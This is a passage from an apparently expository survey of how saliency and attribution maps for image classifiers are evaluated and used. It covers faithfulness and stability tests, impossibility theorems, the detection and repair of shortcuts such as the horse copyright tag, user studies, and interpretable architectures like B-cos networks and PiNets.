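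Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text classifiers by Jay DeYoung and colleagues in 2020, but they apply to images as well. In the three-pixel example with a black baseline, suppose one explanation marks only x₁ and another marks only x₃:

| Marked pixel | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
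| x₁ | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| x₃ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The two criteria rank the explanations in opposite order, and both rankings are correct, because x₁ is redundant but supports more of the score by itself than x₃ does. The criteria also disagree when two pixels are marked, since comprehensiveness is higher for x₁ and x₂ together, while sufficiency is better for x₁ and x₃.

Shanklin and colleagues prove a stronger version with four inputs that are either on or off. They construct one score and three maps, where the first map is best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Switching an input on never lowers the score, so the conflict doesn't require a strange classifier.

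Tests of a map's faithfulness can disagree for several reasons. People might mean different things by faithfulness. They might mean the same thing but fill in its details differently, or agree on the details but make different measurement errors. Better measurement would resolve the disagreement only in the last case. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement is about the details, because a map doesn't come with a definite claim. People can read a marked region as necessary for the prediction, as sufficient for it, or as responsible for a certain share of the score. Researchers have to choose one of these readings before they can test whether the map is true or false.

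Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion fits the criteria they examine, but their choice of criteria favours it. The general form they give for a criterion covers only tests that compare a fixed classifier's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which trains new networks, and would also exclude Zhang and McMillan's test of whether masked images activate the same internal features. In that last case, the disagreement does seem to be about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues also concede that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could count as part of either the claim or the measurement.

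### Unstable maps and unstable classifiers

Many benchmarks give better scores to maps that barely change when the image does. Stability is desirable in practice, since a doctor would hardly trust a map that moved from one lung to the other after an invisible change to the scan. But stability isn't a form of faithfulness. A program that printed the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable, and an accurate map may be unstable because the classifier is. Two nearly identical images show this for the three-pixel classifier:

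| Image | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49, 1) | 1.39 | (1, 1, 0.4) | (0.50, 0.49, 0.40) |
| (0.50, 0.51, 1) | 1.40 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.40) |

Both gradients are exact. They differ because the ReLU switches off between the two images, so the score stops responding to x₁ and x₂. Integrated Gradients is stable here because it averages gradients over the whole path from black, and that path is almost the same for both images. In real networks, the gradient can fail to predict the score after a change of only a fraction of a grey level, so a correct gradient map has to be unstable.

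Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual stability tests penalize the explanation method for weaknesses of the network. These tests count two images as similar if their pixels are close, even if the classifier assigns them different classes, in which case the explanation map ought to change. In one of their examples, adding random noise of at most 0.05 to the pixel values changed the predicted class for about half of the altered images.

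They therefore compare maps only between images that are also similar to the classifier. An altered image x̃ counts as similar if

|f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where f is the score of the predicted class. Their measure of instability is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such images. To find these images, they train a small generative network for each picture, which takes about 46 seconds for a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

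The new stability measure was tested on three image collections, with an accurate and an inaccurate network trained on each. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. Under an older stability measure, Integrated Gradients ranked last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the inaccurate one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order on both networks of each pair. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in these experiments but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful.

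The argument is sound, but the new measure only partly separates the network from the method. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5, and a fall of 5 in one class's score cuts its odds against any rival by a factor of about 150 if the rival's score stays the same. Even a tiny δ wouldn't be enough, because the two images in the table above differ by only 0.01 in score. They would count as similar, and the exact gradient would still look unstable. The measure's definition also doesn't put the maps on a common scale, so a method could appear stable just because its values are small.

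### What contributions can't reveal about nearby images

People often use a map to predict how the classifier would respond to a change. They may take a positive contribution to mean that increasing a pixel's value would raise the score, or a contribution of zero to mean that the score doesn't depend on the pixel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion is safe with any method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Here, "linear" means only that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then a pixel's contribution depends on its own function and no other.

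One pixel is enough to show the idea. Let its brightness be 0.8 and the baseline black. Completeness then fixes the contribution at f(0.8) − f(0), whatever the score does in between. Each row of the table describes a classifier whose score follows straight lines between the listed points:

| Classifier | f(0) | f(0.7) | f(0.8) | f(0.9) | Contribution | Effect of brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
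| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | raises the score |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | lowers the score |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | raises the score |

A, B and C have the same contribution but each respond differently to brightening. A and D are identical between 0.7 and 0.9 but have opposite contributions.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the image and any value for the contribution, we can build a function that has that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues as a straight line outside it. We then adjust the line's slope until the baseline's score gives the chosen contribution. Linearity extends the result to images with many pixels, because each pixel can have its own function of this kind.

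The proof needs two assumptions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user wants to know about. A black baseline does, unless the pixel is almost black itself.
- The set of possible classifiers must be rich enough to include functions with the chosen behaviour nearby and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent any such function made of straight pieces.

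Suppose a user sees only the contributions and has to decide whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on the user's success rates for the least favourable classifier of each kind, one where brightening raises the score and one where it lowers it. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which tossing a coin already achieves with one half for each. The gradient does better if the task is restricted to a small enough neighbourhood, where it always shows correctly whether the score responds to the pixel.

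The theorem doesn't show that SHAP or Integrated Gradients computes its values wrongly, only that a contribution can't answer a question about sensitivity.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible classifiers, and a trained network might not be close to that case. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for the simple family f = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. The sign of the contribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases. But the proof leaves out the baseline's average, so the result holds for baselines that average zero and can fail for others.

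For each of three collections of small images, they also trained ten networks, chose 20 test images, and varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting which way the score would change and at finding the pixels that affected it. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, so completeness can't be the whole reason for the failure. A single pixel barely affects a photograph's score, and the SHAP program for images hides groups of pixels at a time. The experiment therefore gives little information about larger regions, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

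The proposed remedy is to define the task exactly and query the classifier. To find out whether the score responds to a pixel within a range of width δ, the user tries n random values in that range and checks whether any of them changes the score. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of brightness. If it changes by ε at some brightness, it must differ from the original score over an interval of width 2ε/L around that point. Each random query lands in the interval with probability 2ε/(Lδ), unless the interval extends beyond the range. The chance of detecting the effect is therefore

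1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the effect, so five queries have a 92 per cent chance. For ten pixels together, such as a tiny watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent. The guarantee covers every small change to those pixels, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the guarantee is impractical to obtain for a watermark of several hundred pixels.

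### One ranking for every retrained classifier

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns correlated features. They consider rankings of features by importance and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a classifier if it places one feature above another whenever that classifier gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every classifier that the training procedure might produce.
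- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the score.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. One training run might produce f = x₁ + 0.4·x₃ and another f = x₂ + 0.4·x₃. The two classifiers score every training image identically, but the first uses x₁ and not x₂, while the second uses x₂ and not x₁. A complete ranking has to place one of these two pixels above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is stable, it also places x₁ above x₂ for the second classifier, which doesn't use x₁, so it can't be faithful to both classifiers.

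That is essentially the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues have checked by computer. It requires only that two classifiers rank some pair of features in opposite order, a condition they call the Rashomon property. They argue that ordinary training with random starting weights produces such classifiers whenever features are correlated and play interchangeable roles. They surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable importance rankings in 68 per cent.

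The theorem rules out nothing for a single fixed classifier. Ranking the features by their importance to that classifier is faithful and complete, and stability adds no constraint without a second classifier to compare. Caraker and colleagues list using a procedure that always produces the same model as one way to avoid the theorem's limits. Their definition of importance averages over a data set, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a map of one image. The same argument would apply, though, to two classifiers whose maps rank that image's pixels differently.

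The result matters when someone draws conclusions about more than the one classifier being explained. For example, a researcher may want to learn from the maps which signs distinguish a disease, or a hospital may receive a retrained version every few months. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so two equally accurate networks could rely on different ones. But pixels at different positions aren't fully interchangeable, so the prediction that either of two pixels is equally likely to rank higher probably doesn't hold for photographs.

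Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance values over at least 25 independently trained models, which leaves interchangeable features tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it can be wrong about the classifier in use, which may rely on only one of the tied features.

Their result also differs from that of Bilodeau and colleagues. They say the earlier theorem proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

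### Choosing a test from the use

If the right test depends on what a map claims, choosing one has to start with how someone will use the map. Shanklin and colleagues examine a case from lending. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, relative to an applicant whom the bank would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference applicant should be close to the approval line, because the lender must explain why the application fell short of that line.

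The Shapley values are harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors get Shapley values of 2 each, while late payments get 3 and enquiries get 2.5, so a notice that lists two reasons would include only the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

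Measuring the effect of each correction separately would solve this case. But if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would appear in the notice, just as single removal gives x₁ and x₂ no credit in the three-pixel example. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, and they are probably right that no formula can settle it until someone decides what the notice is for.

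For an image classifier, the question often points to the comparison that a test should make:

| Question about a scan | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Would the diagnosis change without the label in the corner? | remove the label, using several fills |
| Could the label produce the diagnosis by itself? | add the label to scans of healthy patients |
| Would a slightly darker scan get the same result? | darken the scan by realistic amounts |
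| How much of the score comes from the lesion? | compare predicted and measured drops for regions of several sizes |
| Why this disease and not a similar one? | remove regions and record the difference between the two scores |

An average over a thousand scans suits a comparison of two explanation methods, but it can hide a small group of scans on which the better method fails badly. For a medical device, the share of scans on which the explanation map misses a decisive region is more informative. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, a method's rank on ImageNet was a poor guide to its rank on CT scans, which is a strong reason to run the test on the classifier and kind of image in question.

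Developers should choose their test before they see the maps. With several reasonable tests available, someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that favours the method they already like. If the question concerns a single region they can name in advance, such as the label in the corner, they can make the comparison directly and don't need a map.

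## Using maps to find what a classifier relies on

A map is most useful when nobody yet knows which region to test. In the best-known example, Bach and colleagues used LRP to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. They measured average precision, which is 100 per cent if every picture that contains the class scores higher than every picture that doesn't.

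| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |

On horses, these figures give almost no reason to prefer one classifier to the other.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The network's map for a picture of a horse marked the horse. The Fisher classifier's map put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The tag was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't the object itself.

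The map alone didn't prove this, because maps can highlight a conspicuous mark that a classifier hardly uses. Bach and colleagues therefore edited the tag out and ran both classifiers again. The network's map barely changed, while the Fisher classifier's map changed completely. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that without the tag, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher classifier detected a horse. So the classifier needed the tag to recognise the horse in the original photograph, and the tag could produce the label without a horse.

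The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. A classifier that recognised only the tag would miss the other four fifths, so the tag alone can't explain an average precision of 80 per cent. Many of the remaining pictures come from riding competitions, and the Fisher classifier relied partly on the hurdles in those.

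To recognize boats, the Fisher classifier relied on the water below them, while the network relied on their outline. In an image of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for a boat, but the Fisher classifier found strong evidence against one and labelled the image "aeroplane". To recognize sheep, the Fisher classifier used the texture of the wool. It also treated grass as evidence for sheep and a human face as evidence against them.

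Bach and colleagues attribute the network's better behaviour to its depth and to training on many classes at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", while the Fisher classifier was trained only on the small PASCAL collection. They also point out that the Fisher classifier computes separate features for eight areas of the picture, which makes it easy to rely on whatever appears in one corner. The comparison therefore doesn't show that networks in general ignore such tags. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the maps of a network trained to represent uncertainty marked the watermark on one horse picture with high certainty, and the rider on another.

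### Measuring the use of context

To compare whole classes, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Their outside-inside relevance ratio divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p]

Here P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, |P| is the number of pixels in a set, and R is a pixel's relevance. A high ratio means the classifier bases its score largely on the surroundings.

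The Fisher classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water and sky, and also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which share indoor scenes. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues suggest this is because a street doesn't help to tell the three apart. The network's ratios were relatively high for indoor furniture, probably because those objects often appear together.

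The ratio depends on which pixels enter the averages. Suppose the box covers 40 per cent of a picture and receives half the relevance, spread evenly, while a tag outside it covers 1 per cent and receives the other half. If the outside average includes every pixel outside the box, the ratio is 0.67, which suggests that the classifier concentrates on the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues average only the pixels with positive relevance, which gives a ratio of 40 for the same map. This also stops positive and negative relevance from cancelling.

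Neither version can detect a shortcut inside the box, such as a saddle. A box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle also contains a lot of sky, which counts as part of the object. A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault, since water is reasonable evidence for a boat if the boats the classifier has to recognise will always be at sea.

### Searching many maps at once

PASCAL VOC 2007 has 9,963 pictures, too many for anyone to study map by map. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps into groups:

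1. Compute an LRP map of the class for every picture.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. Examine the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. Show a person examples from each group.

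SpRAy clusters maps instead of photographs, so two horses that look alike can end up in different groups if the classifier recognised them for different reasons. It found four strategies in the Fisher classifier: a horse with its rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

It also found that the network, which had looked sound in 2015, relied on a shortcut. The network needs square pictures, so a program padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut.

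SpRAy split one kind of tag into two groups, presumably because the tag's position in the shrunken map depends on the picture's shape. A shortcut that appears in a different place each time would be harder to find. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by averaging each map within segments, such as all the pixels a segmentation program labels as snow, and collecting the averages in a table. On altered ImageNet pictures and a set of photographs called BAR, the tables revealed shortcuts in only a small share of the images. The method depends on the segmentation program separating the shortcut from the rest of the picture.

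Some shortcuts aren't visible to people. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and may use it to predict a disease. To detect such shortcuts, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average importance. They compare the tested network's ranking with those of two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. It would be a warning sign if the tested network's ranking were closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking was, even if no single map looked odd.

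### Shortcuts in foundation models

Developers now often train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has learned to turn pictures into feature vectors without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, which explains why a model finds two pictures similar. The similarity is the dot product of their feature vectors, so it is a sum with one product per feature. For every feature k, the program computes one LRP map for each picture, multiplies every value in the first map by every value in the second, and adds up the results:

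BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ is the k-th feature, and ⊗ means multiplying all pairs. The result gives a number for every pair of places in the two pictures and requires no labels.

One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to medical pictures and their captions, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier built on it reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the healthy and sick patients came largely from different collections. On the collection that contained both, the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of 25 negative X-rays (40 per cent). BiLRP traced PubMedCLIP's high similarity scores for pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to text printed on both images. This is consistent with the text causing the false alarms but doesn't prove it.

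The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger because it includes tests on selected or edited pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish, using features from CLIP and two other general models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. These two models had learned to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the second column, every picture has a logo added. The last column includes only fish pictures with people in them, with the classes balanced.

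| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Of the three models, only CLIP relied on a logo that often appears on garbage trucks. For fish, all three responded mainly to the people holding the fish. Even the network trained with labels lost 2 points on those pictures, so part of the drop may be because they are harder.

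Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. When a model is trained to match crops of the same photograph, recognising a person in the middle is an easy way to do it, because the person appears in most of the crops.

They also studied anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of intact products and flag anything different. One detector compares pictures pixel by pixel. Its maps mostly marked the real defects, but they also assigned some relevance to the background. When they divided the relevance by level of detail as well as by place, they found that the background part came from very fine detail. They then switched to a program for shrinking the photographs that improved picture quality but smoothed such detail away. As a result, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

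Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detection model it studied.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In most of these cases, researchers who knew about shortcuts studied the maps closely. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps would alert someone to a shortcut they didn't already suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the images of children before puberty.

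They first checked that each network really used the shortcut. They added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. A network had to switch in more than 85 per cent of cases to count as relying on the shortcut, and in fewer than 10 per cent to count as normal. They then compared maps with SSIM, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

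| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

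The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network uses it. But the second row is nearly as high, even though the network there ignores the tag, so someone who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude wrongly that the network relies on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew where to look.

The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged pictures don't reveal the shortcut. But by their rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike, so three of the four methods did give different maps for the two networks. Noise could cause much of that difference. In practice, a developer also has only one network, so there are no maps from a second network to compare.

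*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a more encouraging result. The experimenter added a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels to the same corner of every training picture of a car, but not to pictures of cats. On pictures without the marker, the highest value of the Grad-CAM map still fell on that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient map. Because the marker was always in the same place, an empty corner was itself evidence for "cat". A shortcut that moved around would probably show up less clearly in maps of pictures without it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

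A program can also do the searching. For classifiers that receive a picture together with a text, *Which Modality Decides* (2026) measures how much of each prediction comes from the picture, the text and their interaction. Its method flags cases whose shares are unusual for a reference group. In tests on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays with reports, the method caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of the text shortcuts, without a false alarm. A looser threshold caught 81.0 per cent of the text shortcuts but also flagged 4.4 per cent of sound digit cases and 6.7 per cent of sound X-ray cases. The method needs a reference group free of the shortcut, since a tag on every scan from a hospital wouldn't look unusual among other scans from that hospital.

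### Do maps help people?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures with the most influence on the prediction, TCAV results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. The table gives the median ratings.

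| Shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the rating of the shortcut classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who received a warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV has the advantage that somebody has already named the suspected shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, in which attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training pictures did.

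*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) includes a small study of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. The 33 participants saw explanations of bird classifications. They predicted the classifier's decision correctly in 38.4 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM and in 51.5 per cent with part-based explanations from the paper's own classifier. They picked the true species from four candidates in 40.4 and 43.4 per cent of cases respectively, where guessing would give 25. The only significant difference the paper reports is between its own method and another part-based one. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether Grad-CAM is better than no map.

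Other studies ask people to rate maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure plausibility. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* warns that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, so a person's trust in a map is poor evidence that the map helped. Experimenters can check the results when they instead ask people to predict a classifier's output or decide whether to reject the classifier.

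### Confirming and repairing a fault

When a map suggests that a classifier relies on a feature, the next step is to remove the feature from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that don't, as with the horse and the car. Doing both helps because removing the feature may not change the classifier's answer if other evidence also supports that answer, and adding it may not change the answer if the feature works only together with other evidence. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture serves as a control.

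In *Seeing Why* (2026), a paper on quantum and optical image classifiers, one model's maps placed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture. The leopard pictures had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 for the other classes. In the median leopard picture, 89 per cent of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide. Replacing the border with each picture's average brightness cut the accuracy on leopards to 10 per cent and the overall accuracy from 62 to 47 per cent. The repair was to trim 4 per cent from every side, which removed the dark frame.

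The researchers first found the fault in the maps of test pictures, then applied the trim to those same pictures. This weakens the test, because its pictures had influenced the design. The researchers acknowledge this and show that they would have found the same fault in the training pictures. Future studies could avoid the problem by searching the training pictures for faults and keeping the test pictures for the end.

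Developers usually repair the data first, so that the tag no longer predicts the class. They can crop out the tag, paste it into pictures of every class, or collect new pictures. After retraining, they need to check the maps again, because a horse classifier that can no longer use the tag may rely more on hurdles.

Correcting the model avoids collecting new data. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, with no loss on the original pictures. They also added a blur at the anomaly detector's input. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, rose from 0.80 to 0.93 on pictures shrunk by the better program. They recommend repairing the foundation model because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to make the same correction. But some of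 those developers may need the features that a repair removes, for example to read road signs.

Another option is to penalise the map during training. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 that people mark the pixels a network shouldn't use, and that training penalise large gradients at those pixels. How well this works depends on how faithful the map is. Suppose x₁ in the three-pixel example is the copyright tag. Its gradient at (1, 1, 1) is already zero, so the penalty on it is zero too, although the tag alone can raise the score to 1.

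### Replacing the classifier

The last option is to replace the classifier with one that people can interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should do this for decisions with serious consequences instead of trying to explain opaque models. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. A map may also show where a network found its evidence without showing how the network used it. Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning.

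Pixels don't have such a meaning, which is the main difficulty in applying the argument to photographs. An auditor also has to examine the classifier that a hospital actually uses, even if the hospital could have bought a better one. And a readable model can still learn the wrong thing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) notes that classifiers that base their decisions on visual or verbal concepts still learn shortcuts, such as using snow to identify wolves. Its remedy is to have people mark the unwanted concepts, then remove them and retrain the classifier. The fault is easier to correct this way because people can read the concepts.

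B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, make the contribution of each pixel readable. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum wᵀx. A B-cos unit uses weights of length 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

If the input has length 2 and lies at 60 degrees to the weights, the ordinary weighted sum is 1, and with B = 2 the output is 0.5. A unit therefore responds strongly only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training aligns the two. The whole network reduces to f(x) = W(x)·x, and the products of the weights W(x) and the pixel values add up to the score. But W(x) depends on the whole picture, and the map doesn't show how one pixel affected another's weight.

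Tomczyk and colleagues tested a B-cos transformer on eleven image collections. Its accuracy averaged 83.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the best competing method with built-in explanations based on parts. On aircraft the B-cos model scored 59.2 per cent against 91.0, but it was slightly ahead on dogs. The methods don't all start from the same pretrained models, so the gap isn't due only to making the model readable.

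*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents the Hindered Transformer, which largely prevents patches from exchanging information. Only the summary vector collects information from them, so the class score is a sum with one term per patch. The weight of each patch still depends on the others, because the attention step compares them. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as reasonable.

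Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, want the explanation to be the last thing the network computes before the prediction. They object that the weights of a B-cos network appear only after someone rewrites its formula. In their PiNets, a network first calculates a coefficient πᵢ for every pixel, and the final step is

f(x) = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x)·xᵢ

The user can read this sum directly, but the network that produces the coefficients is as hard to interpret as any other. Two PiNets could both give the image (1, 1, 1) the score of 1.4 from the three-pixel example, one with the coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and the other with (0, 0, 1.4).

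Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in small artificial pictures. With an unsuitable design for the part that produces the coefficients, the networks were highly accurate but their maps looked random. With a better design and either a penalty for unstable maps or averaging over ten networks, the maps marked the triangles about as well as Grad-CAM, even with the cut-off tuned for both methods. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data made the results nearly perfect. The PiNets lost no accuracy, but this task was easy, and they may still lose some on photographs. In a test on satellite images, a PiNet trained only on the size of the flooded area learned to outline floods. Its outlines overlapped with the true ones by 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network trained on complete outlines.

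Part-based transformers explain their decisions by pointing to parts such as a wing or a beak. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that attention mixes information between image patches, so the evidence credited to a beak may come from elsewhere in the picture. They tested this by processing each part without the other patches. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on photographs of 200 bird species. The third column shows the accuracy after the last layers were retrained.

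| Classifier | Normal | Parts isolated | Retrained with isolated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

ProtoPNet belongs to the family of prototype classifiers that Rudin helped develop as an interpretable alternative for images. When Tomczyk and colleagues covered a part with a plain colour, the prototype and part-based classifiers still assigned it 66 to 86 per cent of its original evidence.

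IsoPartFormer processes up to six parts of an image separately from the start. It also processes every pair of parts, so evidence that two parts provide only in combination gets its own term. The score is the sum of the terms for parts and pairs. The contribution the model assigned to a part predicted the effect of removing that part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing methods. Processing parts separately lowers accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, compared with the same model with unrestricted attention.

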